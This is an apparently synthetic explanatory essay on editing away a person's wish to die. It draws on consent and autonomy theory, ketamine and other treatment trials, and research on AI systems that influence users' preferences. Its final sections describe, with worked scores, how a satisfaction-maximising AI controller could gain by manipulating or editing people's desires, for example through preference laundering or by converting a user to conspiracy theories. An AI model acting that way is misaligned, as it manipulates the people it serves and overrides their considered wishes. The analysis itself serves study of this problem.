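# Editing a person's desires so that they no longer wish to die

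## What does it mean to edit away a wish to die?

To edit away a wish to die is to remove it by acting on a person's mind, without giving them a reason to live or improving their life. For example, a woman might want to die on Monday and want to go on living on Tuesday, although her circumstances have not changed and nobody has told her anything new. Such a change is an *edit*, and any person, institution or AI system that can make one is a *controller*. Nobody can make a change this clean today. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, 2023) discusses a belief planted by brain stimulation, but does not assume that existing devices can do this. How far psychiatric treatment can already remove wishes to die is a separate, empirical question.

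Editing away a wish to die matters because many people accept that nobody may keep a person alive against that person's will. A controller can follow this rule either by letting the person die or by changing the person's desires so that they no longer want to die. If it does the second, it can truthfully report that everyone in its care is alive by choice.

A popular version of the worry appears in the LessWrong forum thread *How likely is AGI to force us all to be happy forever* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The opening poster is less troubled by the thought of dying than by "losing control of our mind and lifespan". One reply asks whether the change must seem desirable to the person before it or to the person after it. That is the right question to put to a controller, though a forum thread is evidence of very little.

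### Ana, Ben and Carla

Three hypothetical people wish to die for different reasons. Ana has lived for several centuries in good health and is not in pain or despair. She thinks her life is complete. She has wanted to die for decades, and she stands by the wish whenever she reconsiders it. Hers is a *considered* wish to die, meaning one that is stable and that she endorses on reflection. Ben is severely depressed, and his wish to die began with the depression. Carla is lonely and depends on carers who decide when she eats and goes out. She wants to die because of how she lives, and other people could fix most of that.

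Ana's case is fantastic, but some real people have similar wishes. *Understanding death wishes in later life* (Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen, 2026), a review of research on older adults, describes people who see their life as a "closed book". In one Dutch interview study it cites, only three of 31 older people with a wish to die had a history of recurrent depression. Philosophers have also argued about whether a very long life would lead to wishes like Ana's. A New Statesman essay (2019) contrasts Thomas Nagel with Bernard Williams. Nagel would always choose another week over dying in five minutes, and he concludes that he would be glad to live forever. Williams thought that such a life would eventually become wretched. Ana has had enough of life, but she need not be wretched.

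Carla's case is much more familiar. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen report that in one epidemiological study, perceived loneliness predicted wishes to die more strongly than depressive symptoms or chronic illness did.

### Five ways a wish to die can end

A wish to die can end through argument, better circumstances, treatment the person asks for, treatment others impose, or an edit to the person's desires. These differ mostly in what happens to the person's reasons for wanting to die.

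Suppose Ana wants to die because she believes nobody needs her any more, and a friend shows her that she is wrong. Her wish ends because she weighed what her friend showed her, and she could have rejected it. Zohny and colleagues compare this ability to quality control, in which a person checks new material against their other beliefs, desires and values before adopting it.

Carla may stop wishing to die without anyone arguing her out of it, because someone finds people to keep her company and lets her run her own care. Her reasons were about her circumstances, and they no longer apply once those circumstances change. *The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die*, an interview study of patients with advanced disease, reports the same pattern, in which the wish might disappear if the situation improves and might come back if the old triggers do.

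If Ben asks for treatment, a drug bypasses his reasoning in the sense that it changes his wish to die without giving him reasons. But he has judged that he would be better off without the wish, and he takes the drug to act on that judgement. If he refuses and his doctors treat him anyway, the drug and its effect on the wish may be identical, but the doctors have overruled him. The usual defence is that the illness had already damaged his ability to judge. Pronk, Willems and van de Vathorst (2020) report in *Do Doctors Differentiate Between Suicide and Physician-Assisted Death?* that the Dutch psychiatric association takes roughly this view of many suicidal patients, though not all.

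Editing away a wish to die leaves the reasons for it unchanged. Afterward, Ana may still be able to recite everything that once persuaded her that her life was complete. Those reasons no longer move her, even though no new consideration has outweighed them.

These are the clear cases, but the borders between them are disputed. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) quotes the lawyers Bublitz and Merkel, for whom an indirect influence passes through the senses and a direct one reaches the brain by some other route. Zohny and colleagues show that this distinction is not enough on its own by imagining three people. The first hears an argument that the Earth is flat. The second "hears" the same argument through stimulation of the auditory cortex. A device stimulates the third person's brain until they believe the Earth is flat, without ever having assessed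 the idea. The second person is influenced directly but can still think the argument over and laugh at it. Only the third has lost the chance to evaluate the idea.

That test has an awkward result for Ben, since his drug also works without his evaluation. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* accepts a parallel result for drugs that would improve people's moral emotions. It argues that even with consent, such techniques bypass reasoning and make the subject a passive recipient, whereas cognitive therapy demands effort. This seems too severe for Ben, who used his reasoning when he asked for the drug. Zohny and colleagues leave room for a milder verdict, because they think a person who consents to brain stimulation may gain autonomy overall even if some of their mental states come to feel alien.

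It can also be hard to tell when an imposed treatment is an edit. *Punishment as Moral Fortification and Non-Consensual Neurointerventions*, on the treatment of offenders, discusses a proposal to separate interventions that strengthen someone's powers as a moral agent from those that bypass them. The usual example of bypassing is Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*, who gives up violence only because it now makes him feel ill. A treatment that gave Ben back his ability to weigh his life would count as strengthening, while one that deleted the wish and left the rest of the depression alone would be an edit.

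Argument can also gradually become a form of editing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of patients who seem more willing to have an operation when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate. It notes that a speaker may manipulate someone even with accurate information, by choosing what to include. A controller that talks to Carla every day for years would have many such choices. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for when an AI system ostensibly serves a user's wishes while slowly shaping them towards its own ends.

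One response is to limit how much a person's preferences change, regardless of how the change comes about. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures, at each moment, the distance between how a person's preferences would be expected to develop under an AI system's policy, π, and under a reference policy, π₀. The total distance over the period must stay within a budget *B*, and no single step may shift the person by more than δ_max. These limits would stop a system from changing Ana's wishes overnight, but they would also stop it from changing her mind through an afternoon of honest conversation, because the distance is the same in both cases. The measured distance also depends heavily on the baseline. If Ben's depression would have lifted by itself within the year, a system that speeds up his recovery has moved him less than a comparison with his present wishes would suggest.

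One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, but an edit would also work just as well if the controller explained the whole procedure to Ana in advance. In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming all or most of someone's mental states, but the edit at issue here may change only one desire and leave Ana's memories, tastes and sense of humour as they were.

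### Which wish?

Wishes to die are not all of one kind, and an edit does something different to each.

Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen class a wish to die as passive when the person has no plans and takes no steps towards death, and as active when there are plans or steps, which can include simply discussing the wish with others. *An International Consensus Definition of the Wish to Hasten Death*, agreed by 24 experts, distinguishes that wish from acceptance of impending death and from the hope of dying naturally and soon. A controller that confused these could take away a dying person's hard-won peace.

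Wishes also differ in how long they last. In a Dutch survey of 1,794 people aged 58 to 98, which Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen cite, 18.7% had wished to die at some time in their lives, but only 1.4% reported a weak wish and 0.8% a strong one in the past week. We cannot tell from the survey what ended the earlier wishes. The review uses "persistent" only for wishes that have lasted a year or more, whatever their strength. *Persons suffering from severe and persistent mental illness* (Vanhie, Verdegem and colleagues, 2025), a study of 107 users of a Belgian care centre, contrasts the persistent wish with acute suicidality, which comes on suddenly after stressful events.

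A wish to die can last a long time without being well-considered. The Dutch psychiatrists and general practitioners whom Pronk and colleagues interviewed mostly sorted their psychiatric patients' wishes to die into three groups: impulsive, chronic, and well-considered. They saw a chronic wish as a symptom, however long it lasted. One psychiatrist rejected the well-considered category, saying that in 40 years of hospital work he had found only pain, anger and despair behind the supposed weighing of pros and cons. If he is right, there is no one like Ana, or at least not among psychiatric patients. Interviews with about three dozen doctors can show how doctors sort these wishes, but not whether they sort them correctly.

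Some wishes to die are conditional. A patient in *The state of transience* told his wife that life was not worth continuing "if this pain does not go away". *Wishes to die at the end of life* found hypothetical wishes of this sort among patients with cancer, organ failure, neurological disease and frailty. Someone who relieves the pain does what the patient asked, while someone who deletes the wish leaves him with the pain he wanted gone. Carla's wish is also conditional, even if she has never put it that way. Ana's is unconditional, so far as a wish can be, and no improvement in her circumstances would end it.

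People also have wishes about their wishes. Ben may want to die but also want to be rid of that wish, while Ana wants to die and wants her wish to decide what happens. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an influential theory of autonomy on such second-order endorsement. One difficulty is that the higher-level wish may be no more the person's own than the lower one, and checking it against a still higher wish starts a regress. A controller could exploit this difficulty by editing both levels at once.

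Finally, a person can wish to die and wish to live at the same time. Vanhie and colleagues asked people with severe mental illness to rate the statements "I want to die" and "I want to live". Of those who answered "totally yes" to the first, fewer than half answered "totally no" to the second. A wish to die may also serve a purpose. Ohnsorge, Gudat and Rehmann-Sutter (2014), in *What a wish to die can mean*, analysed 116 interviews about 30 terminally ill cancer patients and found that for some of them the wish restored a sense of control or opened a more serious conversation with carers. They had excluded severely depressed patients, so the finding applies more to Carla than to Ben. Suppose Carla says she wants to die partly so that somebody will ask her what is wrong. Editing away the wish would also remove the one thing that might have made somebody ask.

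### Consent, autonomy and the exit

Consent makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, but only within limits. In the example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets a man into her home has not let anyone else in or agreed to be kissed. Likewise, Ben's agreement to take a drug for his low mood does not cover anything else someone might do to his desires while he takes it. For consent to count, the person must also be informed, free and competent. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, treats these conditions as the centre of the philosophical debate. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, substantial treatment of a capable adult without consent is impermissible even if it would help, unless others are in serious danger. When a patient lacks capacity, an earlier directive or a proxy takes over. Ana is a capable adult, so an edit she has not agreed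 to fails this test when the controller makes it. Whether her later approval can make up for this is a separate dispute.

Autonomy means governing one's own life by values that are one's own. Most theories require competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, which they disagree about. An edit could leave Ana fully competent, so any problem would lie in whether her new desire to live is her own. The same doubt applies to the happy slave, who endorses subjection, and to the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, the standard example of an adaptive preference. The wish to die might also have formed without any reasoning. *Refusing Life-Saving Treatment, Adaptive Preferences, and Autonomy* (Varelius 2013) describes a patient, until then eager to live, in whom a bleak prognosis sets off an unconscious process that ends in a preference to die.

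The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. A person's *exit* is their real ability to end their life, or have it ended, if they want to, so it is a freedom in this sense.

Editing away the wish to die is therefore separate from removing the option to die. A controller could edit Ana and leave every option open to her, and she would go on living for another thousand years without choosing to die. It could also remove the option and never touch her mind, in which case she would still autonomously want to die but be unable to. The forum poster's fear of losing control over "mind and lifespan" does not distinguish the two, and a controller might well do both, but an objection to one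 is not automatically an objection to the other. There is even an argument that removing the option can serve autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consent, David Velleman held that the option of euthanasia exposes patients to family pressure to take it, so removing the option may free them. That could be true of Carla, who already feels that she is in the way, but it is hard to see how it could be true of Ana if nobody is pressing her to die.

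## Can a wish to die be removed with present methods?

Doctors can sometimes stop suicidal thoughts within hours, but the thoughts often return within days or weeks. The fastest results come from ketamine, an anaesthetic that psychiatrists also give in low doses for depression. No study described here shows a treatment removing a wish to die while leaving the rest of a person's mind unchanged.

### Ketamine

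*Ketamine for the acute treatment of severe suicidal ideation* (Abbar, Demattei and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 156 people who had voluntarily entered French hospitals with suicidal thoughts. The trial randomly assigned 73 of them to two infusions of ketamine a day apart and 83 to two infusions of saline. Everyone also received usual care. Clinicians scored suicidal thinking from 0 to 38 and counted 3 or less as full remission. On day 3, 46 of 73 people on ketamine (63.0%) were in remission, compared with 25 of 79 (31.6%) on saline. By week six the figures were 69.5% and 56.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant because so many people on saline had also got better.

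Saline is an imperfect comparison because ketamine can make people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings. Many of them can therefore guess that they have had the drug, and hope may account for some of their improvement. Several trials instead use midazolam, a sedative with noticeable effects that does not treat depression. *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Midazolam-Controlled Trial of Low-Dose Ketamine Infusion* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared single infusions of the two drugs in 84 outpatients in Taiwan whose depression had not responded to at least two antidepressants. On day 3, 14 of the 42 people on ketamine and 3 of the 42 on midazolam answered no to all five questions about suicidal thinking, including one about wishing to be dead. By day 14 the number was seven in each group. Midazolam did not hide which drug people had received very well either, since 29 people on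 ketamine and only 7 on midazolam felt during the infusion that the world was unreal. Ketamine had no detectable effect on suicidal thoughts in the 41 patients whose depression was most resistant to treatment.

Pooling the trials has not settled how large ketamine's effect is. Shen, Gao and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies with 1,380 participants in *A meta-analysis of the effects of ketamine on suicidal ideation*. They estimated that people on ketamine were ten times as likely as people on placebo to be in remission after one day (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 23.7) and four times as likely after 26 days (1.4 to 13.1). These ratios are hard to reconcile with the French trial, whose figures give ratios of about 2 on day 3 and 1.2 at week six. Four of the 14 studies had no comparison group, and the method treated each time point as a separate drug.

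Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Ketamine treatment alleviates suicide ideation in high-risk populations*, pooled 21 studies with 927 participants and found a very large average reduction in suicidal ideation, 1.4 standard deviations, but rated the evidence as low quality. The effect was about twice as big in open-label studies, where patients and staff know who is getting the drug, as in double-blind trials (1.46 against 0.70), and the smaller figure is more believable. The benefit was no longer statistically significant after two weeks, though it may have lasted longer. At one month the estimate was still about 1.4, but so few studies had followed people for that long that the interval ranged from a huge benefit to a slight harm.

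Shah, Sawaira and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Efficacy and Safety of Ketamine Versus Midazolam for Suicidality*, included only the ten trials (649 people) that compared ketamine with midazolam. Ketamine did better on both measures of suicidal thoughts. When they left out one trial, the difference on one measure shrank from 4.3 points to 2.4 and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.08), but they still took this as confirming the result. None of the trials followed patients for more than 14 days.

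It is also unclear which patients benefit. In the French trial, ketamine worked best in people with bipolar disorder. On day 3, 84.6% of those given ketamine were in remission, against 28.0% of those given saline. But *Short-term ketamine use in bipolar depression* reports no significant effect on suicidal thoughts in a midazolam-controlled trial of patients with that illness. For people with depression, like Ben, the French figures were 42.3% and 35.7%. That difference could easily be chance, but the subgroup had only 56 people, so the researchers could also have missed a real benefit. *Ketamine rapidly relieves acute suicidal ideation in cancer patients* reports that cancer patients had lower suicidal-thinking scores on ketamine than on midazolam one and three days after treatment.

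The most hopeful evidence that one dose might have a lasting effect comes from *Effects of ketamine on individual symptoms and symptom networks of depression* (Hossein, Rengasamy and colleagues, 2025), which followed adults with treatment-resistant depression for 30 days after one infusion of ketamine or saline. Among the 89 people in the later analysis who had no active suicidal thoughts on day 1, the thoughts came back less often by day 30 in those given ketamine (P = 0.01). On day 30 itself, though, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people had such thoughts. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and mostly did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also excluded anyone with suicidal intent, and only a quarter of the participants had active suicidal thoughts at the start.

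Repeated doses of ketamine might keep suicidal thoughts away for longer, but Waszak, Opalko and colleagues (2025) found inconsistent results in *Anti-Suicidal Effects of Lithium, Ketamine, and Clozapine*, a review of ten years of research. Addiction is also a risk. Roelandt, Strous and colleagues (2026), in *Ketamine addiction following a single sub-anaesthetic ketamine treatment for acute suicidality*, describe a 25-year-old woman who had fewer suicidal thoughts for a while after one dose in a pilot study, but then sought out illicit ketamine to recreate its calming effect and became addicted. One case cannot show how common this is.

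### Thoughts, attempts and deaths

A drug that reduces suicidal thoughts may not reduce suicide attempts, and a drug that reduces attempts may not reduce deaths.

Suicidal thoughts are the easiest of these to study because every participant has a score, but the scores depend on what people tell researchers and how clinicians interpret it. On day 3 of the French trial, the median clinician rating was 1 for people on ketamine and 8 for people on saline, while the median self-ratings were 7 and 11.5. The typical patient on ketamine still reported some suicidal thinking, though clinicians typically saw almost none.

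Attempts are clearer events, but they are much rarer. Over the six weeks of the French trial, six people on ketamine (8.2%) and eight on saline (9.8%) attempted suicide. One person on ketamine died by suicide, and the trial's oversight committee judged the death unrelated to the treatment. Nobody can conclude anything from numbers this small. The usual formula for how many people each group needs, if a trial is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is

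n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected proportions of people with the event in each group. To show that a drug halves attempts from 10% to 5%, a trial needs about 430 people per group. To show that it halves deaths from 1% to 0.5%, it needs about 4,700. The French trial had about 80. Researchers therefore often study deaths through health records, which cover thousands of people but do not assign treatments at random.

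Evidence about suicide attempts and deaths is very important to doctors, but it is less useful for judging whether a wish to die can be removed. Ana might never make an attempt and still wish to die every day for decades. A drug could also make someone less likely to act on the wish without changing the wish itself.

### Lithium, clozapine, stimulation and therapy

Health records link lithium, a long-established treatment for bipolar disorder, to fewer suicide-related events, but it has done poorly in trials. Waszak and colleagues describe a Swedish study of 51,535 patients, in which suicide-related events were 14% less frequent during periods on lithium than off it. But when researchers randomly assigned American veterans to lithium or placebo on top of their usual care, 25.5% of the lithium group had another suicide-related event, against 23.5% of the placebo group. Among patients who took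 their medication as prescribed, the 12-month rates were 18.8% for lithium and 24.3% for placebo, but only 17% of patients did so, too few for a firm conclusion.

Some of lithium's good record may come from the regular appointments that patients need while they take it. Stopping it also seems dangerous. Two studies of veterans linked stopping to a higher risk of suicide over the next 180 days.

Clozapine, an antipsychotic, has better trial evidence on attempts. In a two-year randomised trial among people with schizophrenia or a related disorder who were at high risk of suicide, those on clozapine made 24–26% fewer attempts than those on olanzapine, another antipsychotic. Waszak and colleagues also report large cohort studies in which people on clozapine were less likely to die by suicide. Neither result shows whether the patients stopped wanting to die. The review suggests that lithium works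 partly by reducing aggression and impulsivity, and that clozapine may also reduce aggression. If so, some patients may want to die as much as before but be less likely to act on it.

There is less evidence for treatments that act on the brain electrically or magnetically. Abbar and colleagues call the evidence for electroconvulsive therapy in suicidal crises weak. Su and colleagues cite a trial in which ten sessions of magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex helped only patients whose depression was less resistant to treatment. Even in those patients, the benefit was to their depression as a whole. Deep brain stimulation, which uses surgically implanted electrodes, is still experimental as a treatment for depression.

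Talking treatments have mixed results. *Recent Interventions for Acute Suicidality Delivered in the Emergency Department* (Hood, Tibbits and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 97 patients in a military emergency department. Some worked out a written plan for coping with a crisis, while others made a "contract for safety", a promise not to attempt suicide. Over six months, the people with a plan made fewer attempts. However, the review also reports that safety contracts have led to worse outcomes than doing nothing, so the trial may overstate the plan's benefit. In a Japanese trial with 914 patients, intensive case management reduced repeated suicidal behaviour for the first six months, but the difference was not significant at 18 months. A brief motivational interview for 159 adolescents worked no better than enhanced usual care.

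Therapy can also leave people's suicidal thoughts no different from those of a comparison group. *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide* followed patients for 24 months in a randomised trial. Suicidal thoughts declined in the patients as a whole, but the researchers found no difference between those who had the therapy and those who did not.

### What the treatments change

None of these treatments selectively removes the wish to die. On day 3 of the French trial, people on ketamine scored lower than people on saline on depression, hopelessness and psychological pain as well as suicidal thoughts. Abbar and colleagues suggest that ketamine relieves mental pain and that the suicidal thoughts fade as a result. Their evidence for that order of events is weak, because accounting for psychological pain barely changed the statistical link between ketamine and patients' own ratings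 of suicidal thoughts (from P = 0.05 to P = 0.07).

Hossein and colleagues examined ketamine's effect on ten symptoms of depression separately. One day after the infusion, the effect was largest on sadness and smaller on pessimism, concentration, energy and sleep. Ketamine had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, which differed between the groups only on day 21. A further analysis suggested that the drug acted most directly on sleep and that the other symptoms may have improved as a result, although the researchers warn that this may not hold outside their sample. If they are right, ketamine might weaken a person's wish to die by improving their sleep.

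There is some evidence that suicidal thoughts can change separately from mood, which would make ketamine's effect a little closer to an edit. In the Taiwanese trial, the benefit to mood lasted 14 days and the benefit to suicidal thoughts lasted about five. But Hossein and colleagues found that the benefit to mood faded before the benefit to suicidal thoughts appeared. Because the two trials conflict on which effect lasts longer, they are poor evidence for a separate mechanism. Even if there were one, the drug would still be changing a great deal else at the same time.

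Strous, Roelandt and colleagues (2025), in *The Ketamine Trial for Acute Suicidality (KETA)*, say that little is known about how ketamine affects suicidality as a distinct phenomenon. They plan to give ketamine or midazolam to 100 acutely suicidal people, whatever their diagnosis.

The choice of participants also limits what these trials can show about editing. Everyone in the French trial had entered hospital voluntarily and signed a consent form, and the researchers excluded people under guardianship. The Taiwanese and American patients gave written consent too. People who volunteer for such a trial probably want to be rid of the thoughts, or at least do not mind losing them. The trials therefore do not show what ketamine would do to someone who wanted to keep the wish.

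### How often the wish passes anyway

Many people stop having suicidal thoughts without any of these treatments. *Understanding the onset and remission of suicidal thoughts in Australian men* (Haregu and Armstrong, 2025) followed 1,049 men who had had such thoughts at some point in their lives. In three later surveys over nine years, 65.5% never reported having had them in the previous 12 months, and 4.1% reported them every time. These figures probably overstate how often current thoughts go away, since some of the men will have stopped having them before the study began. The study also did not analyse treatment, so some of the men may have had help.

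*Baseline factors predictive of serious suicidality at follow-up* gives a similar proportion for a community sample of 6,666 people. Serious suicidality had ended for 5.2% of the sample and continued for 2.7%, so about two-thirds of those who had it at the start no longer did. Another 3.4% had developed it in the meantime.

Recovery can be quick even among people who are ill. *The prevalence of suicidal ideation identified by the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* reports on 32 women with postnatal depression and suicidal thoughts who took part in a treatment trial. After four weeks 56% still had the thoughts, and after 18 weeks 15% did. In *Telehealth-Supported Decision-making Psychiatric Care for Suicidal Ideation*, 77.2% of nearly 4,000 people who received remote psychiatric care had no suicidal thoughts after 12 weeks, compared with 44% of the 100 people in the comparison group. The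 study did not assign people at random, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the groups, but many people in the comparison group recovered too.

Some groups recover less often. Among the Australian men, 47.4% of those with significant depressive symptoms at the start stayed free of suicidal thoughts, compared with 72.6% of the others. The figure was 47.2% for men with a disability and 68.2% for men without one. The disability finding is relevant to Carla, who depends on carers, although the link was only borderline once the researchers accounted for other factors. According to Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen, wishes to die in later life also rise and fall with health, company and a sense of meaning, and many are reversible.

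### How real are Ben and Ana?

Part of Ben's case is already possible. If he went into hospital tomorrow, his doctors could offer him ketamine, and he might have no wish to die by the end of the week. He might also lose the wish by then on saline and ordinary care, as about a third of the French patients did. Ketamine would be less likely to help if he had been depressed for years and several drugs had failed. If it did work, his mood and sleep would probably improve too, and doctors cannot yet remove the wish while leaving him just as depressed.

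Ana is hypothetical. Nobody has lived for centuries, and nobody has tried these treatments on a calm, considered wish to die in a healthy person. The real people most like her are in a Dutch survey, *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish*. Of 21,294 respondents aged 55 or over, 267 (1.25%) had a persistent wish to die and did not consider themselves severely ill, and 36 (0.17%) wished to actually end their lives. Unlike Ana, the 267 reported considerable health problems. A substantial minority of them said they had wished to die all their lives.

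Treating an illness might not remove the wish to die in people who think their life is complete. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen cite a study of 1,784 people aged 60 and over whose doctors had referred them for specialised mental health care. Of these, 302 wished to die. People who thought their life was complete were more likely to wish to die, however severe their psychiatric symptoms were. Strous and colleagues plan a trial that could include people with no psychiatric diagnosis, but only if they are acutely suicidal, and its main measurement comes three hours after the dose.

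## Why might a controller change the wish instead of respecting it?

A controller that could remove a considered wish to die like Ana's might do so simply because its job was to keep people satisfied. It could satisfy Ana by giving her what she wants or by making her want what she already has. If it aims only at a high satisfaction score, its only reason to choose one over the other would be that one is easier.

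*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which produces more satisfaction than years of encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly content, an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the request. The paper credits this argument partly to the 2019 book *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the paper.

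Carla's case works the same way. A controller could find people to keep her company and let her run her own care, which would take effort every day, or it could edit her once so that she no longer minded her situation. Both would raise her satisfaction, and the edit might take much less effort. A care home that charged by the month would also have a financial motive to keep her alive. Carroll and colleagues think that such economic pressures make the problem worse, but that it would exist even if designers cared only about users' welfare.

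### A model in which the person can change

Most methods of training AI systems assume that a person's preferences stay the same. The usual framework is the Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores that move. The system tries to maximize its total score over a certain number of steps, called its horizon. The reward function represents the person's preferences and never changes.

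Carroll and colleagues let the person change as well as the world. They give the person a *cognitive state*, θ, which covers whatever affects how that person judges outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can score well in one state and badly in another. The model then describes how things change with the expression

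T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that, after the system takes action a, the world will be in state s′ and the person in state θ′. The system can therefore raise its score by changing the world or by changing the person who judges it.

In this model, a system *influences* someone if their cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This is much broader than editing, since it includes being persuaded by a friend's good argument. The model also can't separately represent Ana's wish not to be edited, because a reward function scores actions and events, not the replacement of one reward function by another. Her objection can appear only as a low score for the act of editing.

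### Ana's scores

Suppose the controller can either release Ana, letting her die as she wishes, or edit her and keep her alive. Release scores 0 no matter who judges. The original Ana scores the year of the edit at −30 and each later year at −10. The edited Ana likes her life and scores every year at +10, including, in retrospect, the year of the edit. These numbers are arbitrary, but many others would give the same pattern.

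The result depends on which Ana does the scoring. If the Ana who is present in each year scores that year, the original Ana scores the first year and the edited Ana scores the rest, so the total after n years is

−30 + 10(n − 1)

This total is 0 after four years and positive from the fifth. If the final Ana scores every year, the total is 10n and the edit is worthwhile from the first year. If the initial Ana scores every year, the total is −30 − 10(n − 1), which is always negative, so the controller should release her.

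| Years the controller looks ahead | Scored by the Ana present each year | Scored by the final Ana | Scored by the initial Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | +10 | −30 |
| 4 | 0 | +40 | −60 |
| 5 | +10 | +50 | −70 |
| 10 | +60 | +100 | −120 |
| 100 | +960 | +1,000 | −1,020 |

Carroll and colleagues give a similar example. Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, and he rates being shown them at −100. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates being shown more at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that time, a system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him.

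One objection to this way of scoring is that it adds the original Ana's −30 to the edited Ana's +10s as if they were on the same scale. The original Ana might think that no amount of later contentment could make up for the edit. Using only one Ana's scores avoids this problem, but someone has to choose which Ana, and philosophers disagree about whose judgement measures how well her life goes.

### What a very long life does to the total

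Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of Ana's result. Their theorem covers cases in which a person has two possible ways of judging, only deliberate influence can move them from the first to the second, and nothing can move them back. Suppose each step is scored by the person's way of judging at that time, and the system can get a higher long-run average score per step after influencing the person than it could without influencing them. If the system looks far enough ahead, the highest-scoring policy will then be to influence the person.

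This happens because the system bears the cost of the influence once but gets the benefit at every later step. If the edit costs C in its first year and gains g in each later year, it is worthwhile when

n > 1 + C/g

If the original Ana objected more strongly, the edit would only take longer to become worthwhile. If she rated the year of the edit at −3,000 instead of −30, it would be worthwhile from year 302. The same would be true if she kept her rating of −30 but the edited Ana was barely content and rated each year at only +0.1. Ana has already lived for several centuries, so this is not long for her.

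A strong enough objection could still prevent the edit in a life of ordinary length. If Ana had 40 years left, any rating below −390 for the year of the edit would outweigh 39 later years at +10. If she could live indefinitely, the later years would add up without limit, and no finite objection would be enough. A controller might instead count each year as worth only a fraction γ of the year before. The total over an endless life would then be −30 + 10γ/(1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above 0.75. The edit would still be worthwhile unless the controller discounted each successive year by a quarter or more.

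Another response is to make the controller short-sighted. If the Ana who is present scores each year, a controller that looks ahead three years or less would release her. But Carroll and colleagues show that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A system with a short horizon has fewer ways to influence people and less time to benefit from doing so, but it also ignores the long-term costs. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but loses users' trust later, so a system that considers only today would favor it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A short horizon would also be bad for Carla if the benefits of finding her good company took several years to outweigh the effort.

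### The other rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system. Three are the scoring rules in the table, which they call real-time reward, final reward and initial reward.

Initial reward protects Ana only if the controller starts scoring after she has come to want to die. If it learned her preferences when she was 30 and wanted to live, it would count every later year as worth having, so it should edit her as soon as the wish to die appears. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Initial reward can also make someone miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that followed his initial ambition would turn him into a poet and keep him one.

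Under *myopic reward*, the system looks only one step ahead, so it would release Ana because the original Ana scores the first year at −30. This is safe only if the original Ana does the scoring. A controller that asked Ana at the end of the year how it had gone would get a score of +10 from the edited Ana.

Under *constrained real-time reward*, the person's self at the time does the scoring, but the system is not allowed to change how the person's judgement develops. This rules out editing Ana by definition, but it would also rule out most of what teachers and therapists do.

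*Privileged reward* picks out one self as the correct judge and uses that self's scores throughout. The judge might be a hypothetical, ideal version of the person. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, proposed going by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If designers knew what an ideal Ana would want, they would know what to do about her wish, but people who disagree about what to do are likely to disagree about what her ideal self would want too.

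The two remaining objectives are *natural shifts reward*, which is based on how the person would have changed without intervention, and *ParetoUD*, which requires every self to agree. Ben's case shows why they matter.

### Ben's scores

Suppose Ben refuses treatment and his scores are the same as Ana's. Leaving him untreated scores 0 whether the depressed Ben or the recovered Ben is judging. This is unrealistic, but it makes the comparison exact. The depressed Ben gives the year of treatment −30 and each later year −10, while the recovered Ben gives every year +10.

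Many people would say that doctors should treat Ben and that a controller should leave Ana's wish alone, but none of the rules so far gives both results. Real-time reward makes both edits worthwhile from the fifth year, and final reward makes them worthwhile immediately. Initial, myopic and constrained real-time reward rule out both. Privileged reward gives the same answer for Ana and Ben as long as the designers choose the same kind of judge for each, either the self before the change or the self after it.

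Carroll and colleagues make this point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. She does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, including the scores. Someone might reasonably approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, though they could also think the trainer should leave Diana alone. The researchers conclude that we may not be able to identify the right behaviour from the mathematical structure alone.

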